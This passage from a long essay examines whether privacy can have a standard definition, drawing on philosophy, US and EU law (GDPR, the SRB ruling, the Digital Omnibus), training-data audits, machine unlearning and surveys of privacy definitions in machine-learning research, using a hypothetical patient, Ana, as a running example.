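Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016), in *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, do try to explain the disagreement. They argue that disputes about privacy are neither an accident nor something to regret, because they allow the concept to change along with technology and society. The term "essentially contested" comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it in 1956 to concepts such as democracy and social justice. People disagree about the central cases of such a concept as well as the marginal ones. Gallie gave seven criteria, which in paraphrase are:

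1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that whoever applies it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by giving its parts different weights.
4. It is open, so that changing circumstances can modify it considerably.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and uses it both to attack and to defend.
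6. The rival uses descend from an exemplar whose authority all sides accept.
7. The continuing competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Privacy easily meets the criteria of complexity and rival description. It concerns bodies, decisions and information, and Westin emphasizes a person's control over information, while Gavison emphasizes being inaccessible. It also seems open to modification, since cameras and databases each brought new complaints. O'Hara objects that these added to the older concept without transforming it, because being let alone is still a kind of privacy now that data protection exists. That seems right, but an addition can still be a considerable modification.

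Philosophers and lawyers meet the criterion of mutual recognition, but engineers less clearly do. Solove reports that Ari Waldman interviewed technologists and found that many equated privacy with giving users notice and choice, or confused it with security. Technologists who have never met a rival view of privacy are not contesting it. It is also doubtful that the rival views share an exemplar. Warren and Brandeis's article is the obvious candidate for American lawyers, but philosophers also trace the private sphere to Aristotle's distinction between the household and the city. Finally, it is hard to test whether competition between the views has improved anything.

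O'Hara argues most strongly that privacy fails the first criterion, since solitary confinement is a kind of privacy but hardly a valued achievement. He also imagines a Scandinavian country that publishes people's tax returns, where a few well-connected citizens manage to keep theirs out. This is unfair, but publishing the missing returns or publishing none at all would be equally good remedies. If a country treated some people justly and others unjustly, nobody would suggest treating everyone unjustly. O'Hara concludes that people mostly agree about whether someone has privacy but disagree about whether that is good. He thinks they mostly agree that justice is good but disagree about whether someone has been treated justly.

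The tax example is convincing about privacy as a condition but less convincing about the right to privacy, because saying that someone violated a person's privacy normally condemns the act, much as calling it unjust would. The claim that people agree on who has privacy also goes too far, since theorists of access and theorists of control disagree about the neighbour's unused device and about stored email that nobody reads. Gallie's account therefore fits the right to privacy fairly well but the condition rather badly.

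### What the definitions have in common

In *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, Koops and Galič think that the disagreement is less fundamental than it seems. For the purpose of comparison, they define privacy as "having spaces in which you can be yourselves", with the plural "yourselves" allowing for the different roles a person plays with different people. They use this definition to relate six well-known accounts of privacy, including being let alone, control over information, and freedom from the judgement of others. They argue that each account can, to a significant extent, be put in the terms of another. They compare privacy to a kaleidoscope, in which the same pieces of glass form different patterns.

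This works well as an account of what privacy is for. Even Ana's complaint can be made to fit. She can speak freely in a consulting room, but she may hold back if she expects the hospital to reuse what she says.

But two definitions can share a purpose and still disagree about cases. Control in the ordinary sense and limited access both help people to be themselves, yet they imply opposite answers about the unused device. The shared definition does not settle which answer is right, because a person might feel free at home until she hears about the device and feel watched from then on. Koops and Galič want to keep the existing definitions and do not claim that they all mean the same thing. They give a reason to believe that the theorists are talking about related things, which counts against Geuss, but an engineer still has to choose between the theories.

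### Vague, ambiguous or contested

Whether privacy can have a standard definition depends on why its meaning is unsettled. There are at least three possible reasons, and all of them seem to apply.

A vague word has borderline cases. There is no exact number of people who can know about someone's disease before it stops being private, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. A committee can deal with vagueness by drawing a line that is somewhat arbitrary, like a voting age, but that people can accept.

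An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Anonymity", for example, means one thing to Gavison and another to engineers. Solove recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side from him. The man goes round the squirrel if that means circling it, but not if it means being in turn on each side of its body. Giving the two meanings separate names settles the dispute. A committee can deal with ambiguity in the same way, by publishing a separately named definition for each meaning, but it must then give up the hope of a single definition.

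People go on arguing about an essentially contested word even after they have separated its meanings. Suppose we stop saying "privacy" and speak only of control and access. Everyone can agree that the neighbour's unused device reduces your control and that he has not gained access to anything about you. They will still disagree about which of these the law should protect, and which a hospital has promised when it tells patients that it takes their privacy seriously. A committee can choose one for a particular purpose, and the choice may be binding and useful. But the choice favours one side, and those who lose can reasonably go on objecting that the standard protects the wrong thing.

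Much of the disagreement about privacy, including some that seems deep, probably arises because people use the word in different senses. O'Hara notes that debates about which protections American law contains are not debates about the concept, although writers often mix the two. Clearing up such ambiguities would resolve some disputes, but I doubt it would resolve all of them.

### The dimensions of a privacy claim

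Even if no single definition is possible, people can say which kind of privacy they mean. Mulligan and colleagues propose an "analytic", a tool for distinguishing uses of the word. It has fourteen dimensions in five groups: theory, protection, harm, provision and scope. The table applies these dimensions to two complaints Ana might make. One is that the hospital trained its model without asking her. The other is that her employer, with help from a friend at a clinic, used the model to find out where she was treated.

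| Dimension | Question | Training without asking | The employer's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Theory:* object | What does privacy give her? | A say over her records | Her employer's ignorance of where she was treated |
| Justification | Why should she have it? | She gave the information to get treatment | He could use the knowledge against her |
| Contrast concept | What is the opposite of privacy? | Use without a say | Exposure |
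| Exemplar | What is a typical violation? | A hospital passes files to a company for a new purpose | A boss learns that an employee was in a psychiatric ward |
| *Protection:* target | What does privacy protect? | Her three records | The fact that a record was in the training data |
| Subject | Whose privacy is it? | Ana's and every other patient's | Ana's |
| *Harm:* action | What does the harm? | Training the model | Querying it and reading the confidence |
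| Offender | Who does it? | The hospital | The friend, at the employer's request |
| From whom | Against whom does she need privacy? | The hospital, outside her treatment | The employer |
| *Provision:* mechanism | What secures it? | Consent, or leaving her records out | A limit on what outputs reveal about any record |
| Provider | Who has to secure it? | The hospital's management | The engineers who train the model |
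| *Scope:* social boundaries | Where does it apply? | Between treatment and other uses | Between medicine and work |
| Temporal scale | For how long? | From the first reuse of her records | As long as anyone can query the model |
| Quantitative scope | How widely does it apply? | To all 4,000 patients | To anyone whose record an outsider holds |

Privacy is multidimensional because anyone making a claim about it has to answer several separate questions. The dimensions are not scales, so we can't add up the answers to measure how much privacy Ana has. The analytic also does not determine which answers are correct. Someone who thinks Ana has no claim to a say over her records can fill in the first column and then reject what it describes. O'Hara denies that privacy is essentially contested but still finds the analytic very valuable, so its usefulness does not depend on the theory behind it.

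The two complaints concern the same patient and model but differ in nearly every row. If the engineers made it impossible to tell from the model's outputs whether a record was in the training data, that would resolve the complaint about the employer, but Ana could still object that nobody had asked her.

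## What the law protects

Legislators and judges protect privacy without agreeing on what it is. They have dealt with complaints as they arose, so the same legal system may treat privacy as limited access in one rule and as control in another. A hospital can comply with one rule and break the other.

### Four torts and a reasonable expectation

American courts took up Warren and Brandeis's proposal case by case. In *Privacy* (1960), the legal scholar William Prosser reviewed more than three hundred of the resulting decisions and found four different torts, or wrongs for which a victim can sue. He thought they had almost nothing in common except that each interfered with the right to be let alone. Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 that the law against all four protects human dignity, but American courts have mostly kept Prosser's list.

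| Tort | What the defendant did | An example with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Pried into someone's private space or affairs in a highly offensive way, whether or not anything was published | A stranger hides a camera in her hospital room |
| Public disclosure of private facts | Gave publicity to a true but private fact of no legitimate public concern | A clerk posts her diagnosis online |
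| False light | Gave publicity to something false or misleading about someone | A newspaper prints her photograph beside an article on drug abuse |
| Appropriation | Used someone's name or likeness for their own benefit | The hospital advertises its model with her picture |

If nobody misuses the model, Ana's complaint about the training fits none of these torts. The hospital held her records lawfully, published nothing about her and did not use her name or face. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued the company for sorting them by spending habits and renting out the lists. An Illinois court found no intrusion, because the cardholders had given the company the information by using their cards. It found no appropriation either, because a single cardholder's name had little value. Even a clerk who tells Ana's employer about her disease may not be liable for public disclosure,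 since telling one person usually isn't publicity. Many states let patients sue for breach of medical confidence instead.

A different test applies to the government. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search even though they never entered the booth. Later courts adopted the test in Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, under which the Fourth Amendment protects someone who actually expects privacy if society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

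The test protected patients in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which a public hospital had tested pregnant women for cocaine and given the results to the police. The Court held that a typical patient reasonably expects a hospital not to share her results with non-medical staff without her consent. But the test can be circular. Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that the government could lower people's expectations by announcing on television every half hour that it was placing everyone under electronic surveillance. The Court also held in the 1970s that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in records they hand to a bank or a phone company. This rule comes close to equating privacy with secrecy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend it to a week or more of location records from a mobile phone.

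The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind Ana's employer if he runs a private company. Her main protection in the United States would be the federal medical privacy rules issued under HIPAA, a 1996 statute. These rules stop applying to her records once the hospital has removed enough identifying detail.

### Private life and data protection in Europe

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats privacy and data protection as separate rights. Article 7 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law. People have the right to see their data and have errors corrected, and an independent authority supervises compliance.

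Article 7 corresponds to a right in the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Article 8 draws on later laws about data processing, mainly a Council of Europe convention of 1981 and an EU directive of 1995. These laws apply even to data that isn't intimate, because an address list or a payroll can also harm people if it contains errors or is used for a new purpose.

An employer can respect employees' private life under Article 7 and still breach their right to data protection under Article 8. In a 2003 case about Austrian public salaries, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer does not interfere with private life by merely recording what named employees earn, but does by passing the figures to a third party. The records are personal data even if the employer never discloses them, so refusing to let employees see their own entries would breach data protection law.

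It is harder to find an invasion of privacy that EU data protection law does not prohibit, because the law already requires organisations to weigh people's interests. But it exempts what people do purely for household purposes, which may include a man secretly filming a member of his family. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a stepfather had tried to film a 14-year-old girl undressing in the bathroom. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated her right to private life by giving her no adequate remedy.

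If only software processed Ana's records, the training may have interfered very little with her private life. The hospital must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018. It needs a legal basis for the training, must meet a further condition for using health data, and normally has to inform patients of the new purpose. Scientific research can meet the further condition without consent if EU or national law allows it and there are safeguards, but it is debatable whether building a product for other clinics counts as research. The GDPR therefore only partly reflects the control account, because it gives Ana some say but also imposes duties on the hospital that apply whether or not she objects.

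### Personal and anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It does not apply to anonymous data, which either do not relate to such a person or have been altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. Data are pseudonymised if, for example, an organisation has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately.

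Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify them, by the organisation that holds the data or by another person. One such means is singling someone out from a group, which computer scientists have also defined mathematically. The test takes account of objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology, according to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, so a bare possibility of identification is not enough. In *Breyer* (2016), a website operator stored visitors' IP addresses, which only their internet providers could match to names. The Court of Justice held that the operator held personal data if it had legal means of getting the match, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. It would not have such means if identification were illegal or took disproportionate effort.

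Removing Ana's name from her three records may not make them anonymous, because a member of a patients' group could recognise her from her age, sex and rare disease. Someone with a common cold would be much harder to identify from records with the name removed.

### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to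 inform them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that finding.

The Court of Justice reversed the General Court in September 2025, and its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the grounds. The Court held that a comment expressing its author's opinion relates to that author, with no need for further analysis of its content or effects. It agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in every case, since the pseudonyms may effectively prevent other people from identifying the author. But the duty to inform people concerns their relationship with the organisation collecting the data. The agency could identify the authors when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them that Deloitte might receive the data, whether or not the data were personal for Deloitte.

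The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but its findings also apply to the GDPR, which defines personal data in essentially the same way (Data Protection Report, *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, 2025).

Suppose that Ana's hospital replaces names with codes and sends the records to an independent company, which trains the model for its own purposes. The records remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key to the codes and must tell patients about the company. They may not be personal data for the company if it has no reasonable way of finding out who the patients are. The law firm Garrigues points out that a recipient in this position might be unable to answer a request for access or erasure. To answer Ana's request, the company would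 have to find out which records are hers, which the codes are meant to prevent.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

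The member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation. Under these rules, as Cornelißen (2026) describes them in *Daten-Omnibus*, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned, but passing the data to someone who can identify them counts as processing personal data. A contractor who works on another organisation's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR. The Council's rules would write much of the SRB ruling into law.

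As of early December 2026, none of this is in force, and the old definition still applies as the Court of Justice has interpreted it. The Council can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that in February 2027.

The Council's text would also confirm that organisations may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Cornelißen notes a narrower exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that would apply only if the data had entered the training set incidentally. This exception would not cover Ana's hospital, which chose her records because they were medical.

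### Data that anyone can see

Developers who train models on web pages often defend the practice by saying the data were already public. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues tested this defence on DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked much of the flagged material by hand.

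They found credit cards, passports, social security numbers and driving licences. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. They also matched 168 CVs and cover letters to real people online, and estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Most of the matched documents they could date had gone online before 2022, when few of their owners could have expected anyone to train an image generator on them.

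CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default. To test it, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found human faces in 854 where the original detector had found none. That rate implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. Most of these faces were very small, so a viewer could presumably recognise far fewer people than that. The audit does not show that any model reproduces these images.

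The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. It relaxes the rules on sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but this doesn't cover what others post about them. California's consumer privacy law excludes publicly available information, including what people have made public themselves and what has appeared in widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a leaked database was not lawfully made available and a photo behind a login page was not public.

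Oregon's law has a similar exemption. Hong and colleagues argue that developers need consent to use children's data, even from public websites, because Oregon treats all children's data as sensitive. This is doubtful, because sensitive data are a kind of personal data, and they also note that Oregon's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information.

Hong and colleagues also report that someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links. If a clinic had carelessly put Ana's chart online, she might get the same answer. She could have the page taken down, but the image would remain in copies people had already downloaded.

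### Whether a model is personal data

If Ana's hospital deletes all 10,000 records after training, it still has the model. If the model's parameters are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis under the GDPR to store or copy them, and patients' rights extend to them. If they are not, the GDPR still covers the training and the patient details that doctors enter into the model, but not the parameters.

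In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model contains no personal data. Training cuts text into short fragments and adjusts numbers that represent the relations between them, and the authority held that none of these numbers refers to a particular person. It acknowledged that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but doubted that such attacks were reasonably likely to be used. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and unlawful training does not by itself make using the model unlawful.

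The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024 that December, holding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally. Authorities should decide case by case, and developers should document how they chose the data and trained the model, and which attacks they tested it against.

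Hamburg's argument rests mainly on how a model stores information, whereas the Board's test depends on what someone can extract from it. The Board's approach seems better, because a compressed patient list contains no readable names either, yet it isn't anonymous. Hamburg could answer that opening the compressed file recovers every name, while a model returns very little of its training data. That is a good reason to treat many models as anonymous, but it supports the Board's test because it concerns what people can extract.

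California's legislature settled the question with AB 1008, in force since January 2025, under which personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. The amendment sets no threshold for how likely the output must be. Read literally, it would cover any diagnostic model, because a diagnosis of a doctor's current patient is also personal information. The amendment would probably not help Ana, because California's law exempts most patient information that the federal medical rules already cover.

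In November 2025, a Munich court held in a copyright case against OpenAI that a model's parameters contained song lyrics that the model could reproduce. The case did not concern personal data, but the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) observes that data protection law still doesn't directly settle the status of memorised information. The paper proposes that memorising personal data is a form of processing that needs a legal justification even if nobody extracts the data, and that the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes accessible or moves into another setting. This view gives Ana a possible complaint before anyone attacks the model, but it doesn't treat an unattacked model as equivalent to a published file.

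The hospital's model outputs only probabilities, so it cannot reproduce Ana's records. But her employer can still infer from the model's confidence that she was probably a patient there. The Board lists this attack, called membership inference, among those that developers should test for, so the hospital cannot call the model anonymous just because it stores no records. If the SRB ruling also applies to models, whether the model is anonymous may depend on who holds it. The hospital can inspect the parameters and run as many tests as it likes, while a clinic that can only send queries may have no reasonable way to learn anything about the patients in the training data.

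### Erasure and unlearning

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the data are no longer necessary, the organisation processed them unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties to keep records, and research that erasure would seriously impair. Ana probably can't make the hospital destroy her medical file, which it needs for her treatment and usually has to keep by law. She has a better chance of getting her records removed from the training set.

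Erasing data in one place does not necessarily make the information unavailable elsewhere. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to recover debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google might have to remove the links from those results, but the newspaper could keep the notices online.

Removing someone's records from a trained model is harder than deleting a file. KC and colleagues point out that a model need not keep a person's data as a separate record that an engineer could find and delete. Machine unlearning is the technical attempt to remove the influence of the data anyway. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the records to remove, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

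*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *S*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* ∖ *S*)

where *D* ∖ *S* is the training data without the removed records. The definition compares probability distributions because training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Exact unlearning means that nobody could tell from the result whether the hospital had removed Ana's records afterwards or had never used them.

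Retraining from the beginning meets this definition but can take a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. If the hospital divides its 4,000 patients into twenty groups of 200, Ana's three records affect only one model, and the hospital can remove them by retraining that model, with roughly a twentieth of the work. But the other nineteen models' training data may include no cases of her disease, so the combined model may be worse at recognising it even if she leaves her records in.

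Developers mostly use approximate methods to make large language models unlearn information, adjusting the existing parameters until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. This can hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The treated models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83 per cent when the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory. American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model itself. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

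Even exact unlearning guarantees only that the model behaves like one trained without the removed records, and such a model may still reveal something about the person. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) emphasise that the remaining data can be enough for a model to produce information that developers meant to remove. The hospital could honour Ana's request in full, and a clinic's doctor could still learn of her disease from the model if other patients in the training set have it.

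If nobody else in the training set has Ana's disease, the model may no longer recognise it after unlearning her record, and a clinic that has kept the old answers can see the change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that an attacker who compares a model's outputs before and after a deletion can sometimes infer whose record was removed, even where an attack on the original model alone would have failed. The hospital could reduce this risk by removing many patients' records at once, but Ana would then have to wait for her erasure, and a change affecting only her disease might still be noticeable.

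## How machine-learning papers use the word

Machine-learning researchers have no text comparable to the GDPR, whose wording lawyers can argue over when they disagree about personal data. Five researchers wrote in the Computing Community Consortium's *Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016) that there was "no single, agreed-upon definition" of privacy and that the word covered a variety of distinct concerns. This was a small committee's view ten years ago, but papers published since then do define privacy in different ways.

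### Definitions in individual papers

Jafarigol and Trafalis (2023) use three notions of privacy within a few pages of *The Paradox of Noise*. They first call privacy "the individual's autonomy in collecting, storing, sharing, and analysis of personal data", which is close to Westin's view. They then adopt a definition they credit to Gavison, "the protection from being brought to the attention of others", although attention is only one of the three elements in Gavison's account. Their mathematics uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a procedure's outputs. Their experiments add random noise to image classifiers in five ways and weigh the amount of noise against accuracy. These experiments treat more noise as more privacy and cannot show whether anyone had autonomy over their data.

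In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) describe privacy as a system's ability "to preserve private data information" and take differential privacy as the formal definition, calling it the most popular. They then warn that researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness without reaching a firm consensus, but they give no such warning about privacy, so a reader could easily conclude that its meaning is settled.

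A paper can also report an epsilon or an attack's success rate without defining privacy. According to *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* (van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues, 2025), technical papers often don't even state whether they mean the privacy of the people in the data, of the model's users, or of the organisation that controls the model. The critique does not count such papers, and a few examples cannot show how common each definition is.

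### What 1,322 papers study

Mireshghallah and Li measured something different, the types of incident that privacy research could help to identify or prevent. They collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences, three on security, three on machine learning and two on language processing. They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on privacy in modern machine learning and sort them by type of incident.

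| Type of incident | Typical research topics | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leak from a model | Membership inference, extraction, differentially private training, unlearning | 48.4% |
| User data are exposed to or by the provider | Computing on encrypted data, training without pooling the data, running models on the user's own device | 43.6% |
| Someone infers a person's attributes | Working out where a photo was taken, profiling people from their writing | 5.8% |
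| Data leak through a model's context or an AI agent | Contextual integrity, hidden instructions that hijack a model | 2.0% |
| Someone aggregates public facts about a person | Gathering personal information scattered across the web | 0.2% |

The two largest types make up 92 per cent of the papers. The other three make up 4.4 per cent of papers at machine-learning conferences, compared with 13.4 per cent at security conferences and 20 per cent at language conferences. Mireshghallah and Li attribute the imbalance to the research communities that have formed around particular techniques, such as differential privacy and encryption.

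They checked GPT-4.1's work by hand. To check how it selected papers, they labelled 50 from each kind of conference and found the model right on all of the security and language papers and on 96 per cent of the machine-learning papers. To check how it sorted them, they labelled another sample of 50, and the model was again right on 96 per cent. That is accurate enough to support the two large shares but not the smallest ones, because an error rate of 4 per cent would affect about 53 of the 1,322 papers, while the two rarest types together contain about 29. A random sample of 50 would typically include only one paper of either rare type.

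The survey also counts papers by topic rather than by the definition of privacy they state. A paper that defines privacy as autonomy and then adds noise during training would count under leaks of training data. So would a paper that tests whether membership inference succeeds and one that makes a model unlearn a record, although these rely on different notions of privacy. The second type, which Mireshghallah and Li describe as the leakage of chats, would also include a paper on training a model across several hospitals without pooling their scans. The survey is good evidence that most researchers work on a narrow range of threats, but it doesn't show whether they share a definition of privacy.

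### What goes wrong outside the laboratory

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, started from incidents instead of research. They searched a database of AI controversies curated by journalists and found 321 cases, up to August 2023, in which an AI product in use had put people's privacy at risk. They sorted the cases into twelve types of risk adapted from Solove's taxonomy, and one case could count under several.

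The most common risks were intrusion into people's physical space (160 cases), surveillance (150), exclusion (leaving people without notice or control, 149) and identification (124). Aggregation (49), disclosure (45) and secondary use (39) were much less common. Lee and colleagues also added a risk that Solove had not listed, the use of AI to guess someone's character or sexual orientation from their face or voice (27).

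Lee and colleagues classify a case much like Ana's as disclosure. In that case, Britain's National Health Service shared the records of 1.6 million patients with Google to develop a model that detects kidney injury.

Leaks of training data fall under insecurity, which had only 17 cases. In one, the chatbot Lee Luda revealed names and home addresses from the conversations its developers had trained it on. In 12 of the 17 cases the AI had not made the problem worse, and not all of the other five were leaks from a model. Training-data leaks, the threat that nearly half the surveyed papers address, therefore account for at most five of the 321 incidents.

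This doesn't prove that researchers are studying the wrong things. A successful membership inference attack may leave no trace, so journalists are less likely to report it than a camera they can see. Most of the incidents also predate the widespread use of chatbots, and studying a threat before it has hurt many people is sensible. Some of the popular techniques would also reduce surveillance. For example, a voice assistant that runs entirely on its owner's device need not send recordings to a company. But no way of training a model protects passers-by from a city that films them to recognise their faces. The comparison at least supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that current technical methods address only some of the risks AI creates or worsens.

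### Eighty metrics and two hundred variants

*Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2015) discusses more than eighty ways of measuring privacy in various fields of computing. It reports that researchers frequently propose new metrics instead of using existing ones, which often makes their studies impossible to compare.

Eighty metrics don't imply eighty definitions, however. *Evaluating the Strength of Genomic Privacy Metrics* (2016) points out that some metrics are complementary because they measure different aspects of privacy. One metric might measure how confidently an attacker can tell that Ana was a patient, and another how accurately he can guess her diagnosis. The hospital could report both without contradiction, but reporting only the more favorable one could make the model look safer than it is.

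Differential privacy alone has more than 200 variants and extensions, according to *Differential Privacy* (2022). A 2020 taxonomy by the computer scientists Damien Desfontaines and Balázs Pejó sorts them into seven categories by the part of the original definition that each one changes, such as how much computing power the adversary has.

That number also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) observes that most variants relax or reinterpret the original definition rather than introduce a new notion of privacy. Many only make the calculations tighter. But some change whom the guarantee protects people from. In the usual version, patients trust the hospital with their records, and the hospital adds noise to what it releases. In the local version, patients add noise before handing anything over, so they don't have to trust the hospital.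 That could work for a survey, but a doctor treating Ana needs her real test results.

### Whether differential privacy is already the standard

Arguably, machine learning does have a standard definition of privacy, because differential privacy has prevailed over the alternatives. Zhang et al. and Jafarigol and Trafalis both use it when they need a formula. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau also use it, and NIST has published guidelines on it.

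In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST released for comment, Near and Darais (2023) call differential privacy a mathematical definition of what privacy means. But they describe the guidelines as only "a first step toward building standards" for such guarantees. They report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and how to choose the value remains an open question.

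A standard definition would also have to specify what the guarantee protects, known as the privacy unit, because people who agree on differential privacy may still choose different units. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with the same epsilon are not directly comparable if their units differ. Their definition compares datasets that differ in one individual's data, whereas the one in *Machine Learning Testing* compares datasets that differ in one entry. The second guarantee is weaker for someone with three entries, because it limits the influence of each entry rather than of all three together.

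Near and Darais also describe the limits of differential privacy. It does not protect data while an organisation collects and stores them, so it offers no defence against a thief who copies the raw records. It also does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from facts about others. If statistics show that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does, even if nobody collected his data. The clinic doctor who learns of Ana's disease from a model trained without her records makes a similar inference. When Near and Darais discuss privacy in general, they refer to NIST's Privacy Framework, which describes it as a state that safeguards values such as autonomy and dignity. NIST therefore uses a broader notion of privacy than differential privacy.

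NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025. In its announcement, it still blamed "a lack of standards" for difficulties in using differential privacy, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, spoke of "many gray areas". Differential privacy does have the best claim to be the field's standard formal definition. But a finished standard would cover how far the hospital should limit what the model reveals about Ana, not whether the hospital may train on her records at all.

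### Whose interests the definitions serve

A more hostile criticism is that mathematical definitions suit the organisations that hold the data better than the people the data describe. Van Daalen and colleagues make this charge against machine-learning research in general. A leak can expose a company to fines, reveal its trade secrets and damage its reputation even when nobody can link the leaked data to a person, so research on preventing leaks protects the company first. In their examples, researchers count it as a privacy problem if a model leaks the blood type of a patient whom hardly anyone could identify, but might not if a company labels a woman as pregnant when she has told nobody.

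Van Daalen and colleagues also argue that a project preserves privacy only if its purpose, the training, the use of the model and the choice of technique are all acceptable. Technology companies prefer to discuss the last three because these have technical solutions. A company can then promote its privacy-preserving methods while targeting people with advertisements based on their private lives. In 2018 a woman described how Facebook kept showing her advertisements for baby products after her child was stillborn. Van Daalen and colleagues add that large companies fund much academic AI research, and they recommend that developers estimate the likely harm to data subjects separately for each project.

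The best reply is that people need precise definitions to hold companies to their promises. The Computing Community Consortium's report, which denied that privacy had a single definition, also urged researchers to define each concern precisely and test it rigorously. Ana can't show that the hospital has broken a promise to respect her privacy unless someone has said what would break it. Estimates of harm might serve companies even better than formulas do, because a company would often make the estimate itself and could skew it more easily than a proof.

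Differential privacy also protects unusual people, whom an estimate of typical harm may overlook. Van Daalen and colleagues complain that studies of attacks treat every record as unique enough to identify someone, and argue that good practice is to remove outliers before training. In this hospital, that would remove Ana and most of what the model could learn about her disease.

They also consider it extremely unlikely that anyone would re-identify patients in a medical dataset, because there is no easily accessible public database to match it against. Near and Darais describe a counterexample, which shows that the second database need not be medical. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records without names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth against public voter registration data.

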